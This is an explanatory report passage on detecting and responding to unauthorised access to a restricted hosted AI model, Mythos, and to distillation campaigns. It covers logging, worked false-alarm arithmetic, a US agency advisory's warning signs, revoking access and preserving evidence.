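After searching an organisation's network for intruders, CISA (2025) recommended logging login attempts, the commands people run and the connections computers make. It also recommended storing these logs centrally, outside the systems they describe, so that an intruder can't tamper with them. For a hosted model, the developer should also record which model each request was for. In the Mythos case, this record would have shown a contractor's account using a model that Anthropic had not assigned to it. The developer should keep the log under its own control, because a contractor who misuses a system may be able to edit logs stored on it.

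A log helps only if a person or program checks it. Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic should have been able to stop the intruders because it could track use, especially since so few people were supposed to have the model. Hart wrote that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access. But Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens told Alger that Anthropic had detected the breach itself. Hart's version fits better with Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report".

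Jake Williams, also quoted by IANS, thought the failure to detect the group cast doubt on Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos. He argued that if the model was as dangerous as the marketing implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have world-class detection of unusual activity. He concluded that Anthropic was holding the model back more for lack of capacity, presumably computing power, than for security. Daring Fireball similarly wrote that Anthropic had either made a colossal mistake or exaggerated the danger.

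Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Williams. IANS reported only the company's general statement that it had no evidence its own systems were affected.

Williams was right about the monitoring, but his conclusion about Anthropic's motives doesn't follow. Organisations sometimes guard dangerous things badly, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that Mythos was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, so the danger was more than marketing. Limited computing power may also have been a reason for the restricted release.

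Anthropic had some excuse for missing the group, because the group's requests were harmless, but it could still have caught them by comparing the accounts that used Mythos with its approved list.

### Why most alarms can be false

A spy using an approved user's stolen login would pass that comparison, so a developer also needs to look for unusual behaviour, which is difficult when hostile users are rare.

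Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model has one million accounts and 100 of them are hostile. A detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It produces 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are true. If each alarm takes an hour to check, one full-time analyst would need about 27 weeks to check them all.

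Now suppose that the developer restricts the model to 5,000 approved users and keeps the same detector.

| | Open product | Approved list, equally few hostile accounts | Approved list, five hostile accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hostile accounts | 100 | 0.5 on average | 5 |
| True alarms | 95 | about 0.5 | about 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 5 | about 5 |
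| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 9% | 49% |

If hostile users are as rare on the list as they were among the public, 9 per cent of the alarms are still real. But the developer has only five or six alarms to check, and it can phone the user's employer about each one. It could accept a false-alarm rate ten times as high, to catch more careful intruders, and still have only about 50 alarms to check.

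Hostile users may be more common on the list, because a state has more reason to want a restricted model than one it can buy. If five accounts are hostile, about half of the alarms are real.

A large distillation campaign is easier to detect than a single spy. If 24,000 of the million accounts were hostile, about as many as in the campaigns that Anthropic alleged, the same detector would produce 22,800 true alarms and fewer than 1,000 false ones, so about 96 per cent of alarms would be true. The 95 per cent detection rate is also more plausible for accounts that send requests all day than for a spy who asks one question a week.

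### The defences in the September advisory

The American agencies wrote their September 2026 advisory about campaigns of this size. Help Net Security lists the warning signs they suggested looking for:

- use that continues day and night without a person's normal breaks
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once
- one person's subscription doing as much work as a whole company
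- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in the details that identify a user

A busy legitimate customer can produce some of the same signs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) therefore advises against treating volume alone as proof. It recommends comparing payment details, network addresses and requests across accounts. In the example with 100 hostile accounts, if this second check confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain. About 63 per cent of the remaining alarms are then real.

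The agencies also recommend making the answers a suspect receives less useful for training another model. A developer can show less of the model's reasoning, reach the same correct answer by different routes, or vary the style. It can also add controlled noise to the answers (differential privacy), but this can make them less accurate for everyone who receives them. Once a developer has confirmed that someone is maliciously distilling its model, the agencies accept that it may alter that person's answers without telling them. They want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because an evaluator who unknowingly tested a weakened model would publish the wrong results.

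Keeping the change secret makes sense, because a collector who knew of it would switch to another account. But it also means that innocent customers can't complain. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. In the example, a developer would weaken its answers to about 1,000 innocent customers if it acted after the first alarm, and to about 50 if it waited for the second check. The secrecy may not last long, since the agencies say that Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

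The developer of a restricted model like Mythos has little reason to quietly weaken the model's answers. The model has few users, so the developer can suspend a suspicious account while it asks the user's employer about the activity.

The agencies also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share internet addresses, the timing of requests and other clues. A campaign that spreads its requests over several companies may look harmless to each of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share this information. The advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or how the law would protect companies that took part.

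### Cutting off access

Closing one account does little against an organised campaign. The agencies say that when a developer blocks one route, collectors' systems automatically switch to another. According to SecureWorld, they also allege that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A developer therefore has to find the linked accounts and close them together.

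Closing accounts should have worked better for Mythos because far fewer accounts could reach it. The developer also has to end open sessions and cancel access keys stored in programs, since an intruder who is already logged in may keep access after a password change. Jeff Brown recommended regularly reviewing who has access and promptly removing access for contractors who have left. It isn't clear whether the group's contractor was still working on the relevant project in April. If not, removing the contractor's permission on time would have kept the group out.

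A delay in revoking access matters more once the method of gaining it is public. If the group still had access on 23 April, as Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, anyone with a similar contractor's login had two days to try a method described in the news.

### How records change the estimate

When a search of the records finds nothing, how far the estimate should fall depends on which kinds of intruder the records could reveal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a state used a restricted model. Half of that chance comes from accounts the developer never approved, and half from stolen logins of approved users. The table shows how much of the 20 per cent remains after a search finds nothing.

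| Records | Chance of catching an unapproved account | Chance of catching a stolen login | Chance of state access after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or nobody searched them | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Complete, but approved users share logins | 95% | 0% | 12% |
| Complete, with one person and one device for each login | 95% | 60% | 5% |

With shared logins, the search nearly rules out the unapproved accounts but provides no evidence against the use of stolen logins. The chance that a state used a stolen login rises slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent, because the search has made another explanation less likely. If approved users had been the only way in, the estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent.

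When a reseller holds the login, the developer may have a complete record of what the account did and still not know whether a student or an intelligence officer was using it.

### The first days after discovery

Whoever discovers an intrusion should save the records before making changes that might destroy them. Companies routinely delete old logs, and closing an account can erase its settings. Copying those settings should take much less time than the full investigation, so it's no reason to leave the intruder connected for days. The developer should preserve:

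- the requests and answers, with the account, device, address and model for each
- login records held by the developer, the contractor and any cloud provider between them
- the permissions of every account that could have reached the model, as they stood at the time of discovery
- records of data leaving the servers that hold the weights
- the contractor's work laptop and messages, so far as the law allows
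- screenshots or other evidence from whoever reported the intrusion

The developer should tell the contractor's employer about the intrusion on the first day, so that the employer stops deleting its logs. It should also tell the FBI, even if the intruder looks like an amateur, because the bureau may recognise the method. In August 2026, American agencies warned about a China-linked hacking group and asked victims to contact the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). Victims should give the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used, the company's name and a person to contact. The developer of an AI model should also say whether the intruder had the weights or only an account, since the response depends on this.

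Other organisations with approved access also need to know quickly, so that they can check their own logins. If the saved requests show that the intruder found flaws in a piece of software, the developer should warn its maker at once. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace told Alger that she was more worried about access to flaws the public doesn't yet know about than about access to the model. Other AI developers need the internet addresses and account details the intruder used, because the same person may be trying to get into their models.

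The public can be told a little later, but a statement is much more useful if it describes the company's search for unauthorised use. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic could have answered much of this by publishing how many accounts had sent requests to Mythos, how many of those accounts it had approved, and the dates its search covered.
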